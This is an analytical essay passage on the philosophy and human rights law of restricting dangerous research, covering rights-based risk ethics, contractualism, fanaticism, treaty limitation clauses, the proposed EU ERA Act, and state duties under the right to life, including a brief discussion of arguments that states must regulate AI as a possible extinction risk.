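Nozick's own answer relies on compensation. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagines people without a government who pay private agencies to protect them. One agency comes to dominate and forbids outsiders from enforcing their rights themselves. As the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains, he justifies the prohibition on the grounds that private enforcement would expose everyone nearby to the risk and fear of open conflict. But the prohibition disadvantages the outsiders, so he thinks they must receive compensation.

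This would let a government stop the imagined experiment if it compensated the scientists for their losses, perhaps by paying for a safer project. Having to compensate them would give the government a reason not to ban things carelessly. Letting the experiment proceed and compensating the victims would not work, because after the worst outcome nobody would be left to pay or be paid.

Rabinowitz (1978), in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, calls Nozick's account of when force may stop a risky act "radically mistaken". Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that Nozick's wider attempt to justify a state fails at every step. Even if compensation is the right response to a ban, a regulator still has to decide how dangerous an experiment must be to justify one.

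Hansson starts from a right not to be put at risk by others, then works out in steps when other considerations override it. If a risk were acceptable whenever someone gained more from it than others lost, a factory could endanger its neighbours to benefit customers far away. If the person at risk had to be the one who gained, anyone who got nothing from strangers' driving could stop the traffic in Stockholm. People could agree to accept the same risk from each other, as drivers do, but they also need to exchange different risks. For example, one person may live near a factory whose products only others use, and use the products of another factory that endangers someone else.

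Hansson therefore allows a risk if it is part of a social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. This condition alone would permit a society where one class does all the dangerous work and is barely better off than outside society. He adds that the system must be equitable, and he presents the resulting rule as preliminary.

The experiment seems to pass, since everyone bears the same risk and expects to gain more than they lose. It would fail if only rich countries received the vaccine. Hansson judges the system as a whole, so he would also have to consider what happens if many laboratories do the same. A thousand such experiments a year would give everyone a one in ten thousand chance of dying each year, and the thousandth would probably be less useful than the first.

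### Asking everyone

In his 2006 lecture *Rationale Risiko-Kriterien für Hochtechnologien?*, the German philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin shows that the same risk can look very different for one person and for a whole country. A healthy middle-aged person has a roughly one in ten thousand chance of dying each year. An extra one-in-a-million risk raises that chance by only 1%, which seems tolerable. Across Germany's 80 million people, it means 80 more deaths a year. German law would not let anyone gain an economic advantage by killing 80 known people, and Nida-Rümelin thinks this should trouble moral philosophers too.

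His approach is deontological, meaning that he judges acts by duties and rights as well as their consequences. He would check whether the people who bear the risk are also the ones who benefit, and whether anyone's risk exceeds what an individual can reasonably be expected to bear. Respect for autonomy would also seem to require each person's consent, but he says this would end all technological development because someone will always refuse. Collective decisions therefore have to replace individual consent, and he thinks they count as collective decisions only if people exchange reasons and are willing to change their minds. Nida-Rümelin, Schulenburg and Rath have since developed an ethics of risk that takes individual rights and justice into account.

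The imagined experiment passes his tests of distribution and individual risk, so whether it is permissible would depend on a collective decision. This is a serious problem because the world's 8 billion people have no institution for making one. If one country's parliament approves the experiment, people in other countries bear the risk without a vote.

Contractualists hold that an act is right only if it can be justified to every person, whether or not people actually vote on it. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon made this view prominent. For contractualists, small complaints never add up to outweigh a large one, so they would save one person from death rather than spare any number of others a headache.

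The right choice is less obvious when nobody knows who will be harmed. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) examines the answer defended in *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015). Suppose a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of complete health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 will die.

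Frick's view is called "ex ante" contractualism because he looks at each child's prospects before anyone acts. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the safe vaccine is worth 8 to each child and the risky one 9.99. Frick would choose the risky vaccine because it is the better bet for every child. An "ex post" contractualist looks at how things will turn out, and would choose the safe vaccine. If the risky one is used, at least one child will almost certainly die, and that child's complaint is stronger than any complaint about a paralysed leg.

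Rüger objects that Frick's view makes right and wrong depend too much on ignorance. He imagines a villain who has locked 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of which is weaker than the others. You must let him either shoot at the weak box, killing the person inside, or shoot at the other 25, whose occupants will survive with injuries that reduce their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you can see who is in the weak box, contractualism requires you to save that person. If the boxes are opaque, Frick's view requires you to let the villain kill whoever is in it, because each hostage's expected well-being is 9.62 if he shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Rüger cannot see why painting over the glass should make it acceptable to let someone be killed. He thinks contractualists should amend the ex post view instead.

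Other critics raise more practical problems. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism cannot explain why the victims of useful but risky activities should receive compensation. Scharding's *Contractualism and risk preferences* (2021) points out that people differ in how much risk they are willing to take, so some could reasonably reject a limit that suits others. Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* proposes counting both the harm people eventually suffer and the risks they live with.

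Frick's view would allow the imagined experiment, since it offers everyone a good bet. If the experiment were instead certain to release a microbe that kills one person in ten million, chosen at random, each person's risk would be the same as before, but about 800 people would definitely die. Frick's view would still allow it, but an ex post contractualist would forbid it, because no number of days in bed outweighs a death.

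The ex post view is less clear about the original version, in which probably nobody dies but everyone might. If improbable deaths count in full, the view forbids most ordinary activities. If they count for very little, risking human extinction is easier to justify than killing 800 people. Most people who worry about catastrophes would judge the two experiments the other way round. Contractualists could reply that a person who dies along with everyone else loses more than their own life, because all the people and projects they cared about are gone too. But they would have to add this to the theory, which otherwise compares people's losses one at a time.

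### When the stakes are high enough

Many people who believe in rights make an exception for disasters. Under threshold deontology, rights must be respected unless the consequences of doing so would be too bad, in which case the consequences determine what is right. For example, it would be wrong to kill one innocent person to save two, but perhaps not to save a million. Nozick left open whether rights must give way to prevent a catastrophe.

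The threshold can reasonably vary with the right. Refusing a scientist permission for an experiment harms them far less than torturing them would, so the refusal should need much less justification. Courts follow similar reasoning when they apply the proportionality test.

Any threshold is hard to locate, especially when the harm is only probable. Suppose a government may override a scientist's freedom only if doing so prevents at least 1,000 expected deaths. The imagined experiment has an expected death toll of 800, so it may go ahead. Two such experiments have a combined expected toll of 1,600, so the government may stop them if it considers them together. Hansson observes that people can group decisions in many ways and that the grouping can strongly influence the result. A laboratory could exploit this by splitting a dangerous programme into small projects, and a regulator could combine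 small projects to justify stopping them.

Counting future lives raises the expected loss from 800 lives to a billion, so the threshold no longer protects any research that carries even a remote chance of extinction. If the government had to be nearly certain of disaster before acting, the threshold would protect almost all research, including some that the government should stop. A workable threshold would need to specify a minimum probability, the size of the harm and which experiments to count together, and the idea of a right doesn't determine any of these.

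### Complaints from people not yet born

The political philosopher Christoph Herrler applies the language of human rights to risks that people now impose on future generations. He argues that it is morally wrong to discriminate against people because of their date of birth. His argument is persuasive when applied to people who will exist whatever happens now. If a virus leaks from a laboratory and is still killing children in 2100, it matters little morally that those children were not alive when it leaked.

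But a large disaster also changes who is born. People meet different partners and have children at different times, so many of the children alive in 2100 would never have existed without the leak. If their lives are worth living, it is hard to say that the leak made them worse off, a difficulty Parfit called the non-identity problem. One answer is that the laboratory can violate a child's right to health even if that child would not otherwise have existed.

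This answer does not cover extinction, because people who never exist have no rights or complaints. Under a theory based on individual complaints, the suffering of later generations matters if a plague leaves survivors, but if it kills everyone, there are no later people whose complaints could matter. Anyone who shares Parfit's view that killing everyone would be far worse than killing 99% therefore needs a reason other than the claims of future individuals, such as the value of humanity's continued existence. Someone who relies only on rights can still object to extinction on behalf of the 8 billion people it would kill.

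### When tiny probabilities decide everything

One problem with risk-focused ethics is that expected value can make even a tiny probability decisive if the possible loss is large enough. Bostrom's figure of 10⁵² future lives assumes that minds can run on computers. On that figure, a one in 10⁴⁰ chance of extinction amounts to an expected loss of a trillion lives. No scientist could show that a project was safer than that, and a regulator who took the figure seriously would have to stop nearly everything. The same reasoning could also justify forcing a reckless experiment on the public because it had a one in 10³⁹ chance of preventing extinction.

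Philosophers call this result "fanaticism" and illustrate it with a story known as Pascal's mugging. In the version told in *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024), a man who says he is a wizard offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for his wallet. The man is almost certainly lying, but the reward is so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

The usual reply is that the risks are not tiny. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in six. Cremer and Kemp, who also work in the field, doubt such figures and say the reply doesn't address what to do about very unlikely risks. They are right that this theoretical question remains. A regulator with good evidence of a 1% risk doesn't need to answer it, but the risk from a single experiment may well be millions of times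 smaller.

Cremer and Kemp suggest ignoring dangers that fail a basic test of plausibility. This would work in practice, although many risks just below the limit could add up to one well above it. Hansson's more fundamental objection is that minimizing expected deaths makes sense for traffic rules, because chance evens out over many accidents, but there is no such averaging after a nuclear war. He compares a 0.1% chance of killing 50 people with a 10% chance of killing one. The first has the lower expected toll, but if the choice comes up only once, he sees no compelling reason to prefer it.

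Some philosophers accept fanaticism because the alternative is also strange. Someone who always refuses to bet on tiny probabilities must at some point let a minute drop in the odds outweigh any increase in the prize. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge good reasons for accepting fanaticism. Although the theoretical dispute is still open, it does not entitle a government to restrict research because of a danger it can describe but has no evidence for.

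### When the response is the danger

Cremer and Kemp's other main objection concerns "response risk", the danger that measures against a catastrophe will themselves do serious harm. The larger the threat, the easier it is for a government to justify emergency powers, and no threat is larger than extinction. Cremer and Kemp call the tendency to respond by reasserting authority the "Stomp Reflex".

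Their examples come mostly from the United States. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it helped form the basis for a vast surveillance network. The threat of nuclear war led to extreme secrecy and to the president having sole power to order a nuclear attack. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency powers, even after the researchers controlled for the disasters' severity. Badly run governments might both rely on emergency powers and protect people poorly, so the study does not show that the powers caused the deaths.

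Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, explain why the problem may be worse for risks than for ordinary threats, which have a particular source and may pass. Because a risk is only a possibility of future harm, measures against it can spread to almost any activity and have no natural end. Hobson and Corry also fear that powerful states will pursue their own interests in the name of humanity.

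Both papers criticize Bostrom's proposal for worldwide surveillance. Bostrom warned that it could protect despots, so the disagreement is partly about how much weight to give that danger. His defenders can reply that doing nothing is also risky and that a fair comparison must include both risks. Cremer and Kemp answer that there is little evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. They add that the organizations most likely to create catastrophic technologies, such as armed forces and large technology companies, often control the surveillance.

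Cremer and Kemp still accept some limits on research. They criticize Bostrom and others for dismissing bans and moratoriums too quickly, citing a 1976 convention against hostile weather modification that seems to have curtailed such research. They would rather stop a few dangerous technologies than put everyone under surveillance. Their objection therefore has much less force against a narrow funding rule or a licence for a few laboratories than against emergency powers.

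As a democratic remedy, they want citizens' assemblies to discuss policies against existential risk and ordinary citizens to approve them, partly because diverse groups make fewer mistakes and partly because voters are unlikely to accept a policy that might kill them. But the public can misjudge risks badly. Nida-Rümelin cites a survey in which American college students guessed that smoking killed 2,400 people a year in the United States, when the real figure was about 150,000. Hansson answers such worries by arguing that experts make mistakes too, and that the public can rationally take this into account.

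Democratic approval would also leave scientists exposed to the majority. Voters may oppose a safe line of research because it sounds frightening, or for reasons unrelated to safety. A scientist in that position needs a right that holds even after a fair vote, and so do people threatened by a dangerous experiment that the majority has voted to allow.

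## What human rights treaties protect and when they allow limits

Anyone using human rights law to defend or stop an experiment must first find a text that binds the government concerned. The United States and China, the two countries that spend the most on research, have each ratified only one of two companion UN covenants. The United States has ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), which protects publication. It signed the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (ICESCR), which mentions scientific research by name, in 1977 but has never ratified it. China ratified the ICESCR in 2001 but has not ratified the ICCPR.

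In Europe, scientists can also turn to the European Convention on Human Rights, the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and, in Germany, the constitution (the Basic Law).

| Provision | Who must follow it | What it protects | Where the limits are |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICESCR, Article 15(3) | The states that ratified it, more than 170 | The "freedom indispensable for scientific research and creative activity" | Article 4, a single clause for the whole covenant |
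| ICCPR, Article 19 | The states that ratified it, also more than 170 | Seeking, receiving and imparting information and ideas of all kinds | Article 19(3), with a list of permitted aims |
| European Convention, Article 10 | The 46 members of the Council of Europe | Holding opinions, and receiving and imparting information and ideas | Article 10(2), with a longer list |
| EU Charter, Article 13 | EU institutions, and member states when they implement EU law | Scientific research "free of constraint", and academic freedom | Article 52(1), a single clause for the whole Charter |
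| German Basic Law, Article 5(3) | All German public authorities | Art, scholarship, research and teaching | No written clause for research |

Only three of these provisions mention research. The other two protect expression, so a virologist can rely on either if a ministry forbids publication. If the ministry closes the laboratory, the virologist has to argue that doing experiments is a way of "seeking" information, a word that appears in the ICCPR but not in Article 10 of the European Convention.

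The ICCPR also protects people from researchers. Article 7 forbids medical or scientific experiments on anyone without their free consent, with no exceptions. Applying it to research on a dangerous virus would stretch its meaning, because people who might catch the virus if it escaped are not subjects of the experiment.

The EU Charter says that research shall be "free of constraint", but Article 52(1) allows limits that have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, and are necessary and proportionate. According to the Charter's official explanations, states may limit research on the grounds listed in Article 10 of the European Convention.

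Germany's Basic Law is the most unusual of the five because Article 5(2), which lets general laws limit freedom of expression, does not extend to research. Article 5(3), which protects research, sets only one condition, that teachers stay loyal to the constitution. German lawyers conclude that parliament may restrict research only to protect something else in the constitution, so an economic policy or a moral objection is not enough by itself. Restrictions meant to prevent a catastrophe such as a pandemic are hardly any harder to justify than they would be if Article 5(2) covered research, because Article 2(2) protects life and physical integrity, and Article 20a obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life, "mindful also of its responsibility" towards future generations.

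### What the drafters argued about

The drafters of Article 15 of the ICESCR deliberately did not state what science is for. During the negotiations on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, the Soviet Union proposed that science should serve progress, democracy and international peace. Most delegations refused, and similar proposals failed in the negotiations on the covenant. Opponents feared that a government able to decide what counted as progress would use that power to control research. *Anticipation under the human right to science* (2023) mentions "scientific socialism" and "biological laws" as examples of the political misuse of science that worried people at the time.

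If the proposal had succeeded, a state could have argued that making a virus deadlier does not serve peace and that the covenant therefore does not protect such work. Because the covenant states no purpose for the freedom, the freedom covers the work, and the state has to justify any restriction.

Delegates also disagreed about the word "indispensable". Some feared it would restrict protection to freedoms that research cannot do without. Others wanted the word because it left room for limits on grounds such as national security, public order and morality. The word stayed in the text, and it can still be read either way. On a narrow reading, a government could argue that virologists can do good science without publishing the exact mutations that make a virus contagious. The broad reading is that the word explains why scientists need freedom and does not limit that freedom.

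The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights is closer to the broad reading, since it counts publication, in principle, as part of the freedom. The drafting history cannot settle the question, because it shows disagreement and because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties treats such history as only a supplementary aid. Lawyers may use it only to confirm what a treaty means, or to interpret the treaty when the ordinary approach leaves the meaning unclear or leads to an absurd result.

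Article 15 protects the freedom of researchers and also gives everyone the right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. A newer argument, made in *Anticipation under the human right to science*, is that this second right includes protection against the harmful effects of science. UN bodies have repeatedly endorsed this idea, though according to the paper it "remains difficult to grasp".

A state can therefore defend a restriction in two ways. It can argue that the research threatens another right, such as the right to life or health, or that the right to science itself provides the reason for the limit. The second argument mainly concerns harm to science as a shared good, as when experiments discriminate against a group. The first is much easier to make about an escaped virus, because courts and governments have long experience with the right to life. State practice on the right to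 science, according to the same article, has never caught up with the theory.

### The test for limits, step by step

Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights has no limitation clause, so the general clause in Article 4 applies. Any limit must be "determined by law", be compatible with the nature of the right, and serve "solely" to promote "the general welfare in a democratic society". The UN committee that monitors the covenant also requires limits to be necessary and proportionate. If a government wanted to forbid a laboratory to make a bird flu virus that spreads between mammals through the air, the ban would have to meet all of these conditions.

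A limit on research first needs a legal basis. The Limburg Principles, guidelines drawn up by international law experts in 1986, call for a national law of general application that is in force when the government applies the limit. Scientists must be able to find the law and foresee how it will affect them. An official who phones a laboratory and asks it to stop has no such basis. A statute against "dangerous biology" might also fail, because virologists could not tell whether it covered their work. Dual-use research is difficult to regulate this way because a precise list of forbidden experiments, though easy to follow, soon goes out of date, while a definition general enough to cover new dangers leaves scientists unsure what is forbidden.

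The ban must also be compatible with the nature of the right, which means that it must leave the core of the right intact. The state has to show this for the particular measure and can't rely on general assurances. A ban on one type of experiment would probably pass, and a ban on virology would probably fail. The requirement gives less guidance on cases in between because it is circular. A limit must leave the core intact to satisfy Article 4, but the committee's list of core obligations includes removing limits on research that are incompatible with Article 4.

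A limit's purpose must be to promote the general welfare. The drafters left out national security, public order and morals because they did not think these were good reasons to limit rights such as food and health. Preventing a pandemic clearly promotes the general welfare, but protecting a military advantage may not. The committee can review a government's claim that a limit serves the general welfare. Some scholars would still accept national security as a purpose because they think human rights law changes with circumstances. Governments worried about catastrophic risk hardly need that change, since an event that kills a large part of humanity harms the general welfare on any definition, and it would mostly help governments with weaker reasons for limiting rights.

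Lawyers disagree about whether the words "in a democratic society" add anything. The Limburg Principles treat them as a further restriction on what states may do. UN bodies seldom explain the phrase and have mainly used it to require that limits be necessary and proportionate.

A limit is necessary if it meets a pressing social need. An outbreak in the laboratory's city would clearly create one. It is less clear whether a one in ten million chance of a global plague does, since the need would be enormous but would arise only if the plague happened. Neither Article 4 nor the committee's comment gives a minimum probability.

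Finally, the ban must be proportionate. If several measures could reasonably achieve the aim, the committee requires the state to choose the one that restricts rights least, and the burden on the right must not outweigh the benefit. The result can depend heavily on how the government describes its aim. Suppose the laboratory has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of leaking the virus, and better seals and training would reduce this to 1 in 100,000. If the government aims to bring the risk below 1 in 50,000, a ban is unlawful because the safety measures are enough, but if it aims to eliminate the risk, only a ban would achieve that.

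A government could therefore set a goal so ambitious that no milder measure would meet it, and then only the comparison of burdens and benefits could rule out the restriction. If a leak would kill 10 million people, a 1-in-100,000 annual risk remaining after safety measures amounts to 100 expected deaths a year. The government would have to explain why avoiding those deaths is worth more than what the research might achieve, which could include a vaccine that saves many more people.

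### Which limits need the strongest reasons

In *General comment No. 25*, the committee accepts limits on the applications of science to keep products safe, and limits on the research process, particularly to protect the dignity, integrity and consent of participants. But it applies the strict burden of justification to limits on the content of research.

In the bird flu case, rules about airlocks and staff training concern the process, and refusing to approve a vaccine concerns an application. A law that forbids anyone to find out which mutations make the virus spread would restrict content. The ban on making the virus is harder to classify. The government can call it a rule about process, since virologists may still study the question with computer models or harmless fragments of the virus. The virologists can reply that if they need the whole virus to answer the question, banning them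 from making it in effect bans the question. This reply is convincing when no other method works, but much less so when the alternatives are only slower. Because the committee did not define "content", a state can try to avoid the strict burden by calling such a ban a rule about process.

The same document endorses the precautionary principle but says it should not hold back scientific progress that benefits humanity. Precaution lets a state act without proof that harm will occur, but this is compatible with a strict burden of justification if the state must still show that the danger is serious and plausible.

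Article 2(1) of the ICESCR requires states to realize rights progressively, using as much of their available resources as they can. The committee has separate criteria for steps backwards, which it calls retrogressive measures. If a government ends its grants for a field of research because, it says, it has run out of money, Article 4 seems not to apply. In practice, it is hard to tell a spending cut from a limit on a right. Some scholars want a single standard for both, because states could otherwise avoid Article 4 by claiming they lacked money.

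Their argument is strong when a government openly withdraws money because it considers the research too dangerous. The government is then trying to stop the work, and should have to explain why a milder condition on the grant would not be enough.

### When the reason is security

Article 19(3) of the ICCPR, by contrast, states that freedom of expression carries "special duties and responsibilities" and lists the aims that can justify restricting it: the rights and reputations of others, national security, public order, public health and morals. A government that wants to cut the method from a paper about a contagious virus can cite national security or public health directly. The list in Article 10(2) of the European Convention is longer and includes public safety, the prevention of crime and the protection of confidential information. The ICCPR, unlike the ICESCR, also lets states suspend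 some rights in an emergency.

Having more permitted aims does not make a restriction much easier to defend, because it must still have a basis in law and be necessary. In its *General comment No. 34* (2011), the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the ICCPR, asks the state to identify the precise threat and show a direct and immediate connection between it and the expression the state wants to restrict. The Committee also objects to using secrecy laws to prosecute researchers for sharing information of legitimate public interest that does not harm national security.

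The requirement of an immediate connection between expression and harm suits a speech that incites a crowd better than a scientific paper. A published method for making a virus might be available for ten years before anyone misuses it, and nobody can predict who will. A strict reading of "immediate" would therefore protect some of the most dangerous publications. A looser reading, which would allow limits on a paper that removes a major obstacle for an attacker, makes more sense when the harm is irreversible. But it would also let censors restrict more research, since almost any useful paper removes an obstacle for someone.

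Each covenant also contains a clause against the abuse of rights. Under Article 5(1), nobody may rely on the covenant to do anything "aimed at" destroying the rights of others, so a terrorist who makes a plague cannot claim freedom of research. The clause doesn't cover well-meant but risky work, such as a careless virologist's, which is much more common and falls under the test for limits.

States that have ratified both covenants must satisfy both. Article 5(2) of each treaty bars states from using that treaty as a pretext to reduce rights they recognize elsewhere. A government therefore should not be able to use the ICCPR's longer list of aims to weaken the ICESCR's protection of research.

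### The proposed European Research Area Act

The EU Charter deals with freedom of research in two short sentences. On 2 December 2026, the European Commission proposed a much more detailed law, the European Research Area Act. It is the first proposed EU regulation dedicated to the single market for research and innovation, according to *ERA Act proposal* by EU-LIFE, an alliance of European research institutes. A regulation applies directly in every member state, so scientists would not have to wait for national parliaments to pass their own laws.

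Before the European Commission proposed the law, its web page *ERA ACT* listed scientific freedom among the values that the law would "potentially" uphold. The Commission also ordered a study of how well EU countries protect research in law and in practice. SwissCore's *Freedom of scientific research in Europe* describes the study as evidence for future legislation.

The European Parliament asked for a separate law on freedom of research, with its own legal basis, in its *Resolution on the upcoming European Research Area (ERA) Act* (2026), which it passed in March by 399 votes to 78 with 69 abstentions. The Commission has instead put safeguards for research into the ERA Act itself. Mugur (2026), in *Comisia Europeană propune Actul privind Spațiul European de Cercetare (ERA Act)*, traces the Act's central principle, the free movement of researchers, knowledge and technology, to Article 179(1)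 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The legal basis matters because the EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power. Rules that help researchers move between countries fit that article easily, but a general right to freedom of research that people could invoke against their own governments fits less well, and opponents might challenge it in court.

Maassen and Palmowski (2026), in *The EU’s ERA Act will protect research freedom*, report that under the proposal researchers would be free to formulate their own questions, choose their methods and draw conclusions that public authorities do not like. They could also choose how and when to publish, subject to lawful agreements with their funders. Authorities could not require political or ideological approval for research questions, or punish researchers for lawful public statements about their work. States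 would have to protect scientists from threats and harassment.

The proposal would also let governments limit the autonomy of universities and other institutions if this was necessary in the public interest. Institutions could still open or close lines of research, as long as academics had a meaningful part in overseeing those decisions. The proposal gives nobody a right to funding. Member states would remain responsible for their own research and education systems, according to *EU will mehr ausländische Talente anlocken* (News.at, 2026), a report from the Austrian press agency.

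Neither News.at's report nor EU-LIFE's response mentions safety or dual-use research, so it is unclear from them whether the regulation itself does. If researchers may develop their methods as they see fit, a virologist could claim that nobody may require a sealed laboratory. The Commission presumably does not intend this, and the Charter allows the EU to limit research by law to protect life. But some law has to contain the limit, and a regulation that listed the freedoms without mentioning safety would invite disputes about which rule prevails.

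The ban on political approval would also need careful wording. A safety review by a panel of virologists is not political approval, but a minister who dislikes a research subject could present that objection as a safety concern. A safety exception that required experts to publish their reasons would make it easier to tell real safety checks from political ones. Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, could still add this exception if the text lacks it, because they are only beginning to discuss the proposal.

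### What the wording leaves to judgement

Treaty texts can settle some disputes without any estimate of risk. A secret order to stop an experiment has no proper basis in law, so it fails even if the experiment is dangerous. Under the ICESCR, a government may not ban research merely because the majority finds it immoral. A restriction also fails if the government offers no reasons for it.

Most disputes about catastrophic risk are harder, because governments can agree on the test and still reach different results. Suppose one government estimates a one in ten thousand chance that an experiment will start a pandemic, and another estimates one in a billion. The first may consider a ban proportionate while the second considers it absurd, and the covenant doesn't establish which estimate is right. It also doesn't specify how sure a government must be before it acts, or whether a disaster that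 kills everyone is worse than the sum of the individual deaths. Whether states must act against such dangers at all depends on their duties to protect life, which come from other provisions.

Article 20a of the German Basic Law mentions future generations, but Article 4 of the ICESCR refers only to the general welfare and does not specify whether that includes the future lives in Bostrom's estimates. Counting those lives could determine whether a ban's benefits outweigh its burdens.

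*Anticipation under the human right to science* urges caution about weighing costs against benefits in human rights law. It argues that the right to science exists to prevent others from using science merely as an instrument, and that such weighing may treat science that way. The objection is fair, but the committee requires states to compare burdens with benefits, so some weighing is unavoidable.

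The order of the steps limits how far a very large number of lives at stake can justify a restriction. A government must show that its measure has a legal basis, would work and is less restrictive than any effective alternative before the lives at stake are weighed against the right. A ban that would simply move an experiment to a less careful laboratory abroad fails before that weighing, because it would not make those lives any safer.

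## Whether states have a legal duty to prevent catastrophe

Limitation clauses in human rights treaties determine when a government may restrict research, but whether it must do so depends mostly on the right to life. Article 6 of the ICCPR and Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights both require the law to protect this right. At first, lawyers read these articles mainly as limits on what police, soldiers and executioners could do. Since the 1990s, courts have also held states responsible for deaths that private individuals caused or that nobody intended.

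### From restraint to protection

In 1988 a London teacher who had become obsessed with one of his pupils, Ahmet Osman, shot and wounded the boy and killed his father. The family complained that the police had missed a year of warning signs. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a state sometimes has to protect one person from another, but set a demanding test. A state breaches this duty only if the authorities knew or ought to have known of a "real and immediate risk" to the life of an identified person and failed to take measures that might reasonably have averted it.

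The British government wanted the Court to require gross negligence or wilful disregard, but the judges rejected that test as too rigid. They still found no violation of the right to life, because they saw no point at which the police should have realized that the family's lives were in immediate danger. The Court also held that the duty must not place an impossible or disproportionate burden on the authorities. The police must respect suspects' rights, so the judges did not blame the police for presuming the teacher innocent. By the same reasoning, a government that has to protect the public from dangerous research must still respect the researchers' rights.

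Few experiments would meet the *Osman* test, because nobody can name the people an escaped virus would kill, and the virus may never escape. A later case about a rubbish tip fits research much better. In 1993 methane exploded at a municipal tip in Istanbul, causing a landslide that buried slum houses and killed 39 people. Two years earlier, an expert report had warned that the site had no means of preventing such an explosion.

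In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights held that states must regulate dangerous activities according to how much they threaten human life. The rules must cover licensing, operation, security and supervision, and must include procedures for detecting mistakes. The Court particularly emphasized the public's right to information. These duties apply to any dangerous activity, even if the state knows of no specific threat. Because the Turkish authorities knew that methane could explode at the rubbish tip in this case, they also had to take steps to prevent it. They pleaded limited resources, but the Court thought they could have installed a gas-extraction system without excessive expense.

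A laboratory that holds lethal, contagious viruses is almost certainly at least as dangerous as a rubbish tip. The duty applies to any activity that could endanger life, "whether public or not", according to a summary of the case on InforMEA, a UN portal on environmental law. A European state therefore cannot leave a laboratory unregulated just because it is privately funded.

The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36*, adopted in 2018, interprets the ICCPR in a similar way. States must protect life from all reasonably foreseeable threats, including those from private people and companies, and can violate the right to life even if nobody dies. The committee expects due diligence, meaning reasonable measures that do not place a disproportionate burden on the state. On this reading, the United States, which has ratified the ICCPR, would need laws to control dangerous privately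 funded experiments, because its 2026 funding policy does not forbid them. But general comments do not bind states, and the United States has not accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain to the committee.

### The argument for a duty to regulate AI

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate artificial intelligence because it might cause human extinction. Their argument has four steps:

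1. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, so scientific uncertainty does not excuse a state from acting against serious or irreversible harm.
2. The right to life obliges states to protect people from threats, including threats from private companies.
3. Human rights bodies interpret this obligation in a precautionary way, so it covers grave threats that remain uncertain.
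4. Advanced AI may be such a threat, so states must regulate it.

The claim about private companies has the most support. Druzin and colleagues concede that international human rights law does not yet bind companies directly, which leaves the state responsible for controlling them. The state's duty also covers threats that no person is directing. The European Court has held that states must protect people from natural disasters, and Druzin and colleagues reason that states must also protect them from an AI system that has escaped human control.

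Some argue that the right to life is also part of customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have ratified a treaty. This matters for China, a leading developer of AI that has not ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. But showing that states everywhere accept a ban on arbitrary killing is much easier than showing that they accept a duty to regulate technologies whose dangers are disputed.

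Druzin and colleagues also argue that no legitimate aim, such as medical research or national defence, could justify developing AI if the unintended result were extinction. Almost everyone would agree, but a government has to decide before it knows the result, weighing a chance of extinction against benefits that are also uncertain. Extinction would certainly be disproportionate, but that does not determine how large a chance of it a government may accept.

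### Precaution outside environmental law

The 1992 Rio Declaration applies the precautionary principle to environmental damage, and treaties on climate change, the oceans, biodiversity and hazardous chemicals contain similar language. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a "trend" towards making precaution part of customary law. It also held that states sponsoring seabed mining would breach their duty of due diligence if they ignored plausible signs of danger. EU courts also apply the principle to health, and require authorities to act on serious scientific information about possible health risks.

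Druzin and colleagues conclude from this that the precautionary principle also covers AI, but their own footnotes contain much of the evidence against that conclusion. In 1998 the appeals body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) wrote that, at least outside environmental law, the principle "still awaits authoritative formulation". In 2006 a WTO panel on genetically modified products noted that no international court had authoritatively recognized it as general or customary law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst argued in 2007 that in general international law it applies only to the environment.

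In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, treated precaution as a guide to interpreting other rules and did not settle whether it is also a separate rule of customary law.

Even where the precautionary principle applies, it may permit governments to act without requiring them to. In WTO disputes over asbestos and hormone-treated beef, the Appellate Body accepted that governments may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists when they protect health. A government could use the same reasoning to defend trade restrictions on AI products that most experts considered safe. But that reasoning doesn't imply that the government would break the law by following the majority instead.

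The strongest version of the precautionary principle requires anyone who wants to do something risky to prove that it is safe. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that this version lacks sufficient international support, and the ICJ declined to reverse the burden of proof in a 2010 dispute about pulp mills on the River Uruguay. Druzin and colleagues still consider it "logical" to place the burden on AI developers, and would keep AI products off the market until their potential adverse effects "are fully understood". Nobody fully understands how large AI models work, so this would amount to a moratorium on selling them, which goes much further than their conclusion that states must regulate.

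Even if general international law does not require precaution, the argument that states have a legal duty to prevent catastrophe might still hold if the right to life itself requires it. Whether it does depends on how courts and committees treat uncertain threats to life.

### What a government has to know

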